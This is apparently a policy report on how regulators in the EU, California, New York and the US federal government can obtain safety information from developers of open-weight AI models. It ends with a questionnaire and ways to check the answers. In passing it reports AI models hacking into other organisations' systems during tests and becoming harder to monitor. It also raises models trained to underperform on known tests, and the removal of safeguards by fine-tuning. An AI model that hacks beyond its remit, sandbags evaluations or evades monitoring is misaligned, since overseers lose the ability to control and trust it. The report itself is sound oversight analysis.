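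The exemption is based on the idea that an open model is already transparent. But outsiders can't reconstruct a model's test results from its weights, and the exemption doesn't require a company that publishes a moderately capable open model to keep those results for the AI Office.

An open model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Commerce Department's proposed rule. A common way to estimate the operations is to multiply six by the number of parameters active for each token (a word or fragment of a word) and by the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, alarmed much of Washington. It has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, only a third of the Act's threshold.

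The Commission can designate a model below the training-compute threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. Estimating training compute requires the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Anyone can count the parameters in published weights, but nobody can tell from them how many tokens were used. Officials may therefore need the developer to provide the token count before they can determine whether it has to answer the harder questions.

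Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. They have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that they will cross it. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases because compliance may be harder after release. This duty is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring advance warning of an open release, although the provider can publish without waiting for the Commission's approval.

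### The Code of Practice

A provider can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that it complies with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to satisfy the Commission another way. Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed early, while Meta refused. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese laboratory.

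Özcan and colleagues note that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the Code concentrates on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the model. Under its safety chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models, signatories commit to choosing safeguards that suit their planned release method and can withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning. This is a demanding standard for open weights because no known safeguard reliably survives such fine-tuning. Signatories also commit to protecting the weights from theft, but only until they publish or delete them.

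Signatories must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time they release it. They can send the full report up to 15 business days late if they act in good faith and provide an interim version. If the model is open, officials might therefore read the full report three weeks after the weights become public.

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a lower computing threshold for open models. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should apply stricter triggers for capability tests before an open release, since they can't rely on controls afterwards. Z.AI, a Chinese publisher of open weights, helped write their framework and so has endorsed a more cautious principle than the one in European law.

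### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), but enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on time.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and demand access to do so. Article 93 lets it order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses any of these demands, or gives a misleading answer, faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

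The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information", and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. His firm represents such providers. Under EU competition law, a company cannot be fined for declining to answer a "simple request". The AI Act appears stricter, since Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine.

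The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 providers from several regions received them, but Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the Commission did not publish a full list. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the recipients publish open weights, or whether any Chinese laboratory was asked and replied.

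The Commission has pressed hardest on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests last summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

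*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. So after more than three months, the Commission had answers but hadn't yet decided whether anyone had broken the law. That pace is reasonable for investigating closed models, but it would be much too slow if a developer planned to publish weights the following week.

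These incidents have also exposed a gap that matters for open weights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Huxiu commentary argues that a model under internal test may therefore fall outside the duties, however dangerous it is. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach here. The Commission can fairly reply that a duty to give notice of a model that will cross the threshold makes little sense unless it can apply before release. Its guidelines also treat the main training run as the start of a model's life. If the courts read the exclusion broadly, however, the Commission might be unable to demand answers about an open-weight model until the developer publishes it.

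Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could recall AI models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so its leverage over an open-weight developer depends on fines and on the developer's wish to keep doing business in Europe.

Checking developers' answers may be harder than getting them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

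### California, New York and the federal override

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American statute of this kind. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's. The amendments removed a clause that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also replaced the bill's threshold of $100 million in training costs with a revenue test.

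| | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
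| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Large developers in California must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

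A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but the statute's civil penalty applies only to large developers.

Neither state exempts open weights. California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits an open release. But the developer can publish its report when it releases the model, which is too late to prevent anything if the weights are open.

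Neither law gives officials a power like Article 91's to ask any covered developer detailed questions about any model. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation but usually needs some reason to suspect a violation. The state gets the same kind of document from every large developer, but these limits make it harder to ask follow-up questions.

The thresholds also exclude most of the models people download. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the disclosure duties in Europe and California apply mainly to frontier models. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 30 times as much training compute to come under California's law. Illinois may go further, since the Huxiu commentary describes an AI safety measure there that is triggered by development as well as release.

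The federal government has tried to override such laws. A budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would displace conflicting state rules.

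An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override it. In September 2026 the Huxiu commentary still treated California's law as a constraint on developers. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of public concern about AI. Their victory probably makes Congress less likely to override state duties without replacing them, though a deal to replace them with federal ones remains possible.

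### How far the Defense Production Act stretches

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information from "any person" to administer the Act and to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Someone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but an executive would probably take the threat of prison seriously.

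The Commerce Department used this power for its compulsory survey of January 2024 and for the reporting rule it proposed later that year, which it justified mainly as a study of the defence industry. Covington & Burling's *Every Quarter, On the Quarter* (2024) notes that the department expected the answers to help the government decide whether to invest in countering dangerous abilities or preventing theft.

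No court appears to have decided whether that justification is enough for AI safety reporting. The best precedent for the government is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring salt producers to file reports with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Court held that an agency can demand information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law first. The Defense Production Act also defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so questions about stolen weights or a model's ability to attack power grids seem well within that definition.

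The argument gets weaker as the questions move away from defence. It would be hard to justify asking whether an image generator produces sexual abuse material, even though NTIA found the clearest evidence of harm from open weights in that area. Permanent quarterly reporting also looks more like regulation than a study of industry. A developer could use two Supreme Court decisions to challenge such demands. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claimed a power of great economic and political significance under an old statute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reasonable reading.

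A one-off survey about weapons, hacking and the security of weights would probably survive a legal challenge, but a general safety regime would be vulnerable. Even a valid demand would only give the government information, because section 705 gives it no power to stop a company from publishing a model.

The FTC can ask about some subjects outside defence. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets it order companies to file special reports about their business, and in September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions to children. The FTC could use a similar order to ask what a developer knew about the abuse of its open image generator. But the FTC's powers centre on commerce, and a genuine non-profit that publishes models may be outside them.

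### When a compelled answer offends the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies already have to disclose a great deal about their products, so the dispute is over which questions the government can compel them to answer.

In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service, as long as the rule wasn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it held that California probably couldn't make anti-abortion pregnancy centres tell clients about state-funded abortions.

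Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are closer to AI. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found this requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies express views on contested subjects. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law requiring online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the danger. The court found that this law, too, probably compelled businesses to give opinions, although the assessments went to the attorney general on request and not to the public.

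Keeping an answer confidential may therefore not be enough if the question asks for a judgement, though it can help if the question asks for facts. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a First Amendment challenge to a rule requiring an investment manager to report its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and emphasised that the agency was the only audience.

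The legally safest questions to ask an open-weight developer would be factual ones, such as how much computing power the training took, which tests the developer ran, and what the scores were. Asking whether the remaining risk is acceptable is harder to defend legally, though that is often what officials most want to know.

California's statute, SB 53, requires both kinds of answer. A developer challenging it would cite *NetChoice*, because assessing catastrophic risk involves judgement. The state could reply that the harm in *NetChoice* came from children reading or watching lawful speech, while SB 53 deals with events such as a weapon killing more than 50 people. SB 53 also lets developers write their own frameworks rather than adopt the state's categories. The state seems to have the better argument, but the question is open.

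In one early test of a related law, a federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend another California statute that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the statute partly on First Amendment grounds. The ruling was preliminary and came from a single trial court.

A rule that made developers wait for officials to approve their answers before publishing would raise a further objection, because it would restrain publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. No court seems to have settled whether model weights get the same protection. People read source code to exchange ideas, which is much harder to say of a file of billions of numbers. A duty to report without waiting for approval avoids most of this problem.

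### A large American firm

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $40 billion trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to publish the weights worldwide. It has to notify the European Commission, document and test the model, and answer the AI Office's questions. If it refuses, it could be fined up to $1.2 billion. California requires a published framework and a report when the model is released, and New York will require much the same from January. A single violation in California could cost the company up to $1 million, or about 13 minutes of its revenue.

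The company does not have to send the federal government routine safety reports. If the Commerce Department sent it a new survey under the Defense Production Act, it would have to reply or persuade a court that the survey was unlawful.

An American developer will almost certainly answer most of these demands, because it has offices, customers and contracts that regulators can reach. It could exclude Europe from the release, but under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the European market takes on the provider's duties. That company would have to answer questions about training it had no part in. The developer could also delay its replies or keep them vague, which may work nearly as well as refusing when the request concerns a planned release.

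### A Chinese laboratory without a European or American office

The AI Act applies to a Chinese laboratory that supplies its model in Europe. If the model poses systemic risk, the laboratory must appoint a representative in the EU, whom the AI Office can question in its place. A provider of a less powerful open-source model needs no representative, so the Commission would have to write to the provider in China.

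In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's open model, over which the authority had almost no leverage.

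A fine might be just as ineffective. Several European authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no European office, tens of millions of euros and have struggled to collect. A Chinese laboratory with European customers or investors would have more to lose than Clearview. But it might need the Chinese government's permission to reply, because China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

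California would first have to show that its courts had jurisdiction. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey courts couldn't hear a case against an English manufacturer whose machine had reached the state through an American distributor. A laboratory that only uploads weights to Hugging Face could argue that it is in the same position, but one that also sells API access to Californians would have a weaker argument. Even if California won, Chinese courts would be unlikely to enforce its penalty. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would not have covered companies organised and operating abroad.

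The Chinese laboratory couldn't rely on the First Amendment to refuse to answer, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But it hardly needs that protection if nobody can punish it for refusing. The Chinese government can make the laboratory answer, but has no obligation to share what it learns.

### An individual who fine-tunes a published model

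Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. A single Nvidia H100, a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, would need nearly 90 years to perform that many operations at a realistic speed. A hobbyist who shares a modified model for free may also fall outside the Act because there is no commercial activity.

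Under California's definition, someone who fine-tunes a frontier model is a frontier developer only if they have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. This is so even though the state counts fine-tuning towards the model's total computing power.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule covered individuals, but with the same threshold. The Defense Production Act itself would let officials question a particular person about a particular model if they knew whom to ask and the answer served one of the Act's purposes. The person could refuse to give answers that might be incriminating, a right the Fifth Amendment gives to people but not companies. A prosecutor investigating a crime could instead get a warrant to search the person's computer.

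A person can therefore spend a few hundred dollars removing the safeguards from a published frontier model and post the result under a new name without having to report to any of these authorities, unless officials already suspect them.

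## What developers disclose when asked, and what a useful answer contains

Where the law can't compel an answer, a government has to rely on what developers choose to disclose. Some disclose a good deal, but their answers tend to describe the work they did instead of its results, or a model with its safeguards in place instead of the weights that people will download.

### The senators' letter to Meta

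In February 2023 Meta offered a new language model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied for it. Within days anyone could download the full weights from BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Blumenthal and Hawley (2023), the leaders of a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, sent Mark Zuckerberg nine questions on 6 June and asked for answers by 15 June.

They asked whether Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked what it had done since to track copies of the model, and requested any takedown notices. They asked about safeguards against fraud and cybercrime, whether Meta could offer access through an API instead, and whether it had a policy on which models were too capable to publish. The last two questions were about its use of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp users' data.

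Several of these were good questions. Meta must have known how many researchers it had approved, and whether any takedown notices existed is a yes-or-no question. A policy on when to withhold a model is still among the most useful things to ask an open-weight developer about. But Meta could have answered the question about what "steps" it took to prevent abuse by listing activities, without revealing whether any of them worked.

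The senators had already concluded that Meta had apparently not done any meaningful risk assessment. They based this largely on its model card and research paper, which described little testing beyond measurements of bias. Meta might have assessed the risks without publishing the results, so a reply would have been valuable. The senators' main example of danger was weaker. LLaMA would write a message from a supposed son asking for money, while ChatGPT refused, but a fraudster could easily write one without a language model.

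If Meta replied, neither side appears to have published the answer. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Later that month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* reported that the company was preparing a version businesses could use. Meta released Llama 2 in July under a licence that allowed most commercial use, so the letter evidently didn't persuade it to stop publishing weights. The Llama 2 paper described safety testing at length, as the senators had wanted, though Meta may have planned this before receiving the letter.

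A letter about chatbots that Meta sent to another senator, Edward Markey, gives some idea of how the company answers such questions. Meta said that internal and external experts red-team its chatbots, and that it was introducing new features in stages so that it could deal with concerns as they arose. Both statements may well be true, but the one about red-teaming doesn't include what the experts found, and Meta can't control a model in stages once people have downloaded it.

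### The invitation of June 2026

In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump asks developers for access to the model itself, which could be much more informative than a letter. According to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) applies the order's classified hacking test and decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access and then help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The government promises in the order to protect the developer's secrets.

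The government's 30 days come before a model is released to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release, as *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) does. The order is written for releases in which the government sees the model first, then the partners, then everybody else, and it sets no minimum time between the last two steps. This suits a company that sells access to a closed model. A developer that simply uploads its weights has no partner stage, so it isn't clear when its 30 days would start.

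The order's test is also limited to hacking ability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone culture a virus might not qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Officials showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited several people who said the framework excludes open models and defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either term. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as applying to open-weight models made by American companies. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, confirmed the exclusion through other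 conversations about the meeting, but reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models later.

These reports rely on unnamed sources, though they agree on the main point. Outsiders can't check them against the framework, which the White House had still not made public as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

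Axios also reported that the framework should not be read as restricting open models after release. That is sensible, because such a restriction would achieve little. But it doesn't justify the exclusion of open models from testing before release, because early testing matters most for these models and their weights are still as private then as those of any closed model.

The government hasn't publicly explained its reasons. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff took part in the meetings and that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump the week before. This shows that Nvidia had access to the people writing the framework, but doesn't establish that it obtained the exemption through that access.

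Secrecy also undermines a voluntary scheme because a company can't sensibly volunteer for a process without knowing what it involves. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners would be. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, although Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, attended. In a coalition letter of 9 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the President to publish the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. This seems right, because a developer could train a model to do badly on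 a test it knew about but would gain no such advantage from knowing whom to contact.

Closed-model developers have cooperated. Forlini notes that the government worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model the same month. But officials had recently forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so other companies had a strong reason to be helpful. A company that plans to publish its weights has less to fear, because the government can't take a model offline once its weights are public.

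### What model cards contain

Developers usually publish some information about their models even when no government asks for it. On Hugging Face, they do this in a model card, a page of documentation that accompanies the weights. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. They searched for safety-related words, grouped under the risk categories that NIST uses for generative AI, and recorded each model's licence and any acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

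| What came with the model | Models | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable-use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Words about information security appeared in the documentation of 288 models, words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and words about harmful bias in 183. Their use varied greatly by developer, with many in model cards from Meta and Google and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. A model's popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how many such words its card used, so developers evidently don't need thorough safety documentation to attract users.

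The share of models with a usage policy depends on whether Qwen models are counted as having one. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, has published a policy, but Qwen's model cards and licences don't mention it, so Chae and colleagues didn't count it. Qwen models make up 19.2 per cent of the sample, and counting them would nearly double the share, to about 40 per cent. Not counting them is defensible, since people are unlikely to follow a policy they have never seen. Even a visible policy may have little legal force when the licence is a standard open-source one such as Apache 2.0, which allows any use.

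Keyword counts are a poor guide to how well a developer has tested its model. "We tested whether the model helps with biological weapons, and it did" and "we did not test for biological weapons" contain much the same words. A developer that pastes a long warning will score higher than one that reports three careful experiments, and a false statement counts as much as a true one. The study also measured the depth of documentation by counting words, so its finding about popularity has the same limit. The most-downloaded models needn't be the most dangerous, since many people download small models because they are cheap to run. A sample from January also can't include Kimi K3, which came out in July.

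The study's observations about what the cards contain are more useful for designing questions. In safety sections, developers often gave general warnings, for instance that a model may produce harmful content, without saying how they had tested it, what had gone wrong or under what conditions. They also rarely disclosed in any standard form which other models had influenced their own, for example by generating training data or grading answers. Without that information, someone who downloads a model can't tell whether its refusals of certain requests came from its developer or from another company's model.

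### What developers add when someone asks

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford-led researchers have published since 2023, provides some evidence that developers disclose more when asked. It scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the computing power they used for training. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information about ten developers, and the average score was 37. For the second, in May 2024, they asked 19 developers to report on each indicator. Fourteen agreed, and their average score was 58. On average, each disclosed information on about 17 indicators that it hadn't made public before.

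That is a large effect for a request with no legal force. But the average probably overstates how much the industry discloses, because it leaves out the five developers that didn't take part. A government that summarises only the answers it receives will make the same mistake. It should publish a list of the developers it asked and mark the ones that didn't reply, even if the answers are confidential. The European Commission's list of companies that signed its Code of Practice works somewhat like this, since anyone can see that Meta isn't on it.

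The average score fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition of the index, but the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. IBM also publishes model weights and scored 95, so open-weight developers don't inevitably score low. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a developer could score well by fully describing a dangerous model.

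Specific questions seem to get more information from developers than an empty model card does, at least from those willing to answer. Officials therefore need a list of questions that suit a model nobody will control.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The best source for such a list is the framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI. They took a general framework for managing the risks of advanced models and replaced the procedures that work only while the developer controls access to the model. The replacements cover six stages, from identifying risks to governing them. Their framework is voluntary and applies only to open-weight models near the frontier. Z.AI publishes such models itself, so it had an interest in rules it could meet.

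In the **risk identification** stage, an open-weight developer has to imagine misuses in advance because it can't discover new dangers by watching its customers, as a closed-model developer can. The framework lists several risks that open release makes worse. One person can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with thousands of others, and nobody can make the people running it label its output. A flaw in a popular model can spread to every product built on it. At the frontier, though, models are so expensive to run and fine-tune that most of the misuse risk comes from well-resourced attackers.

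The framework leaves out loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. That omission is the framework's most doubtful choice. Mitchell cites a Hugging Face analysis that counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models over a few days in July. OpenAI could still withdraw those models, whereas a developer could not withdraw a published model that behaved the same way.

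**Risk thresholds** also have to change. Because an open model has no filters or account checks, the framework treats it as crossing the same threshold as a closed model at a lower level of ability. The developer should judge it by what a well-resourced team could get out of the weights, and consider where people might run it, who they might be, and how well society could cope with the harm. But the framework doesn't say how much lower that level should be, and recommends a "holistic judgment". Two honest developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and an official would struggle to show that either was wrong.

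For **risk analysis**, developers usually give a model prompts and study its answers. This can reveal that a model is dangerous but not how dangerous it might become. Under the framework, developers should also attack the weights directly through fine-tuning, editing and other methods, and give auditors full access to do the same. Developers should compare the results with what existing models can do, and test again after any important change to the training data, tools or manner of release. A model that surpasses the best closed ones needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one far behind them needs only a simplified check. After release, developers must rely on indirect signs, such as altered copies on public sites or the abuse of similar closed models.

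At the risk evaluation stage, the developer puts a model into a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish a green model and must suspend the release of a red one. A closed-model developer can release a yellow model while checking customers' identities and monitoring what they do. For open weights, the framework replaces these measures with staged or restricted release. For example, the developer can release the model to approved researchers, or offer it through an API while deciding whether to release the weights.

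The framework's example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access followed, and Z.AI published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. The partners may have used the time to fix weaknesses in their software. By the final step, though, the model should have been acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, because a green rating requires that. The framework doesn't include the results a reader would need to judge whether it was.

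The standard tools for **risk mitigation**, such as filters on what users ask, work only if users reach the model through the developer. The framework recommends doing most mitigation before training. Studies it cites found that models trained on data without the hazardous material resist malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards, with no loss on unrelated tasks. However, someone can still give the model the missing information in a prompt or let it search for it. Methods for making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have done worse. Researchers have broken some of the best by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

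**Risk governance** normally means committees and review boards inside the developer, but these have no authority over people who later modify or host the model. Under the framework, modifiers, hosts and deployers should have their own procedures, though it does not specify who is responsible when someone alters a model to do harm. The framework also recommends that developers disclose whether a model reasons at length before answering, and whether their safety monitors check all of that reasoning or only the final answer. A hospital that runs its own copy would need to know this, because it would have to do the monitoring itself.

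### A questionnaire for an open-weight release

The questions below are based on these procedures. An official could send them to a developer that intends to publish a model but hasn't yet. The sample answers are invented.

| Question | An evasive answer | A useful answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** When will you publish the weights, and who will have them before then? | "We take a careful, staged approach." | "On 10 March. Eight security firms, listed here, get them on 1 February." | Ask the firms when they got the model and whether they had time to test it |
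| **2.** Which other models did you build on, copy answers from or use to grade answers? | "We used public, licensed and synthetic data." | The name and version of each model, and what it contributed | Compare the weights with those of likely ancestors; inspect training records |
| **3.** What did you remove from the training data, and what does the model still know about it? | "We filtered out harmful content." | The topics, the filtering method, and test scores with and without web search | Have specialists test the model; inspect a sample of the data |
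| **4.** Which dangerous abilities did you test, and what were the results? | "Internal and external experts red-teamed the model extensively." | Every test, the exact version tested, the tools and number of attempts allowed, the scores, and any tests skipped and why | Repeat a random selection of the tests on the same version |
| **5.** What can the model do after a skilled team has tried to make it dangerous? | "It refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests." | The methods, data and budget the team used, and scores before and after | Give an independent team the weights and the same budget |
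| **6.** How much does it add to what people can already download? | "Comparable models are already available." | Scores for named models that had the same tests and the same fine-tuning | Run the tests on the named models, which are already public |
| **7.** What result would have stopped the release, and who could have stopped it? | "Our safety committee approved the release." | A threshold set before testing, the name of the person who decided, and any objections | Read the dated records; interview staff in confidence |
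| **8.** Whom will you warn if someone finds a serious flaw? | "We will respond appropriately." | A contact who is always available, and a list of hosts and large deployers | Send a practice warning and see who receives it |

The fifth question matters most. Suppose the developer reports that its model refuses 98 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. That may be true, but it describes a version that a competent attacker will soon replace. A more useful answer would say that the developer spent $20,000 fine-tuning a copy on biology, that the copy's score on a laboratory troubleshooting test rose from 41 to 58, and that the best model already available scored 57 after the same treatment. Officials would then know roughly what an attacker could get and how little of it is new. The question is reasonable, since OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss, adapting the model for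 biological and cyber misuse and comparing it with other models.

A developer has a reason to attack its own model half-heartedly, because a weak attack produces a reassuring score. Officials should therefore set the attack team's budget and minimum skill themselves. They should also ask for the sixth comparison to be made against models from a year ago as well as today's, since small additions can add up to a large one.

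"We did not test this" can also be a useful answer if the developer explains why. The House committees' letter to DoorDash made skipped tests informative in this way. An official who treats every gap as a failure will encourage developers to run quick, worthless tests to have something to report.

When developers answer should depend on the question. They need to answer the third question while they are planning the training, because they can't easily remove material from a model that has already learned it. They can answer most of the others only after testing, and officials need those answers some weeks before publication to have time to repeat a few of the tests. A developer whose model is well behind the frontier could answer just the second, fourth and sixth questions, probably in a couple of pages.

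Most of the checks require more than reading the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. An auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels and could rule out any serious deception at the highest, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. For now, an official can hope to catch an inflated score or an undisclosed parent model, but probably not a company that has carefully hidden a whole set of tests.

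Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits of AI systems can go out of date within days, because companies keep changing the systems. Open weights are easier to check in this respect, because a published file stays the same, although other people can make altered copies. Officials could ask the developer to submit a cryptographic hash of the final weights with its answers, then compute the hash of the public file on release day. If the two differ, the test results may be for a different model from the one people are downloading.

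## What public consultation can establish, and how fast

A questionnaire sent to a developer can only bring out what the developer knows, which doesn't include how a small clinic uses its model or what happened at a school where pupils used one to make fake nude pictures of a classmate. A public consultation can reach people who do know these things, if they hear about it and respond. It is much less useful for finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and it may take longer than an open model needs to catch up with a closed one.

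### What commenters know

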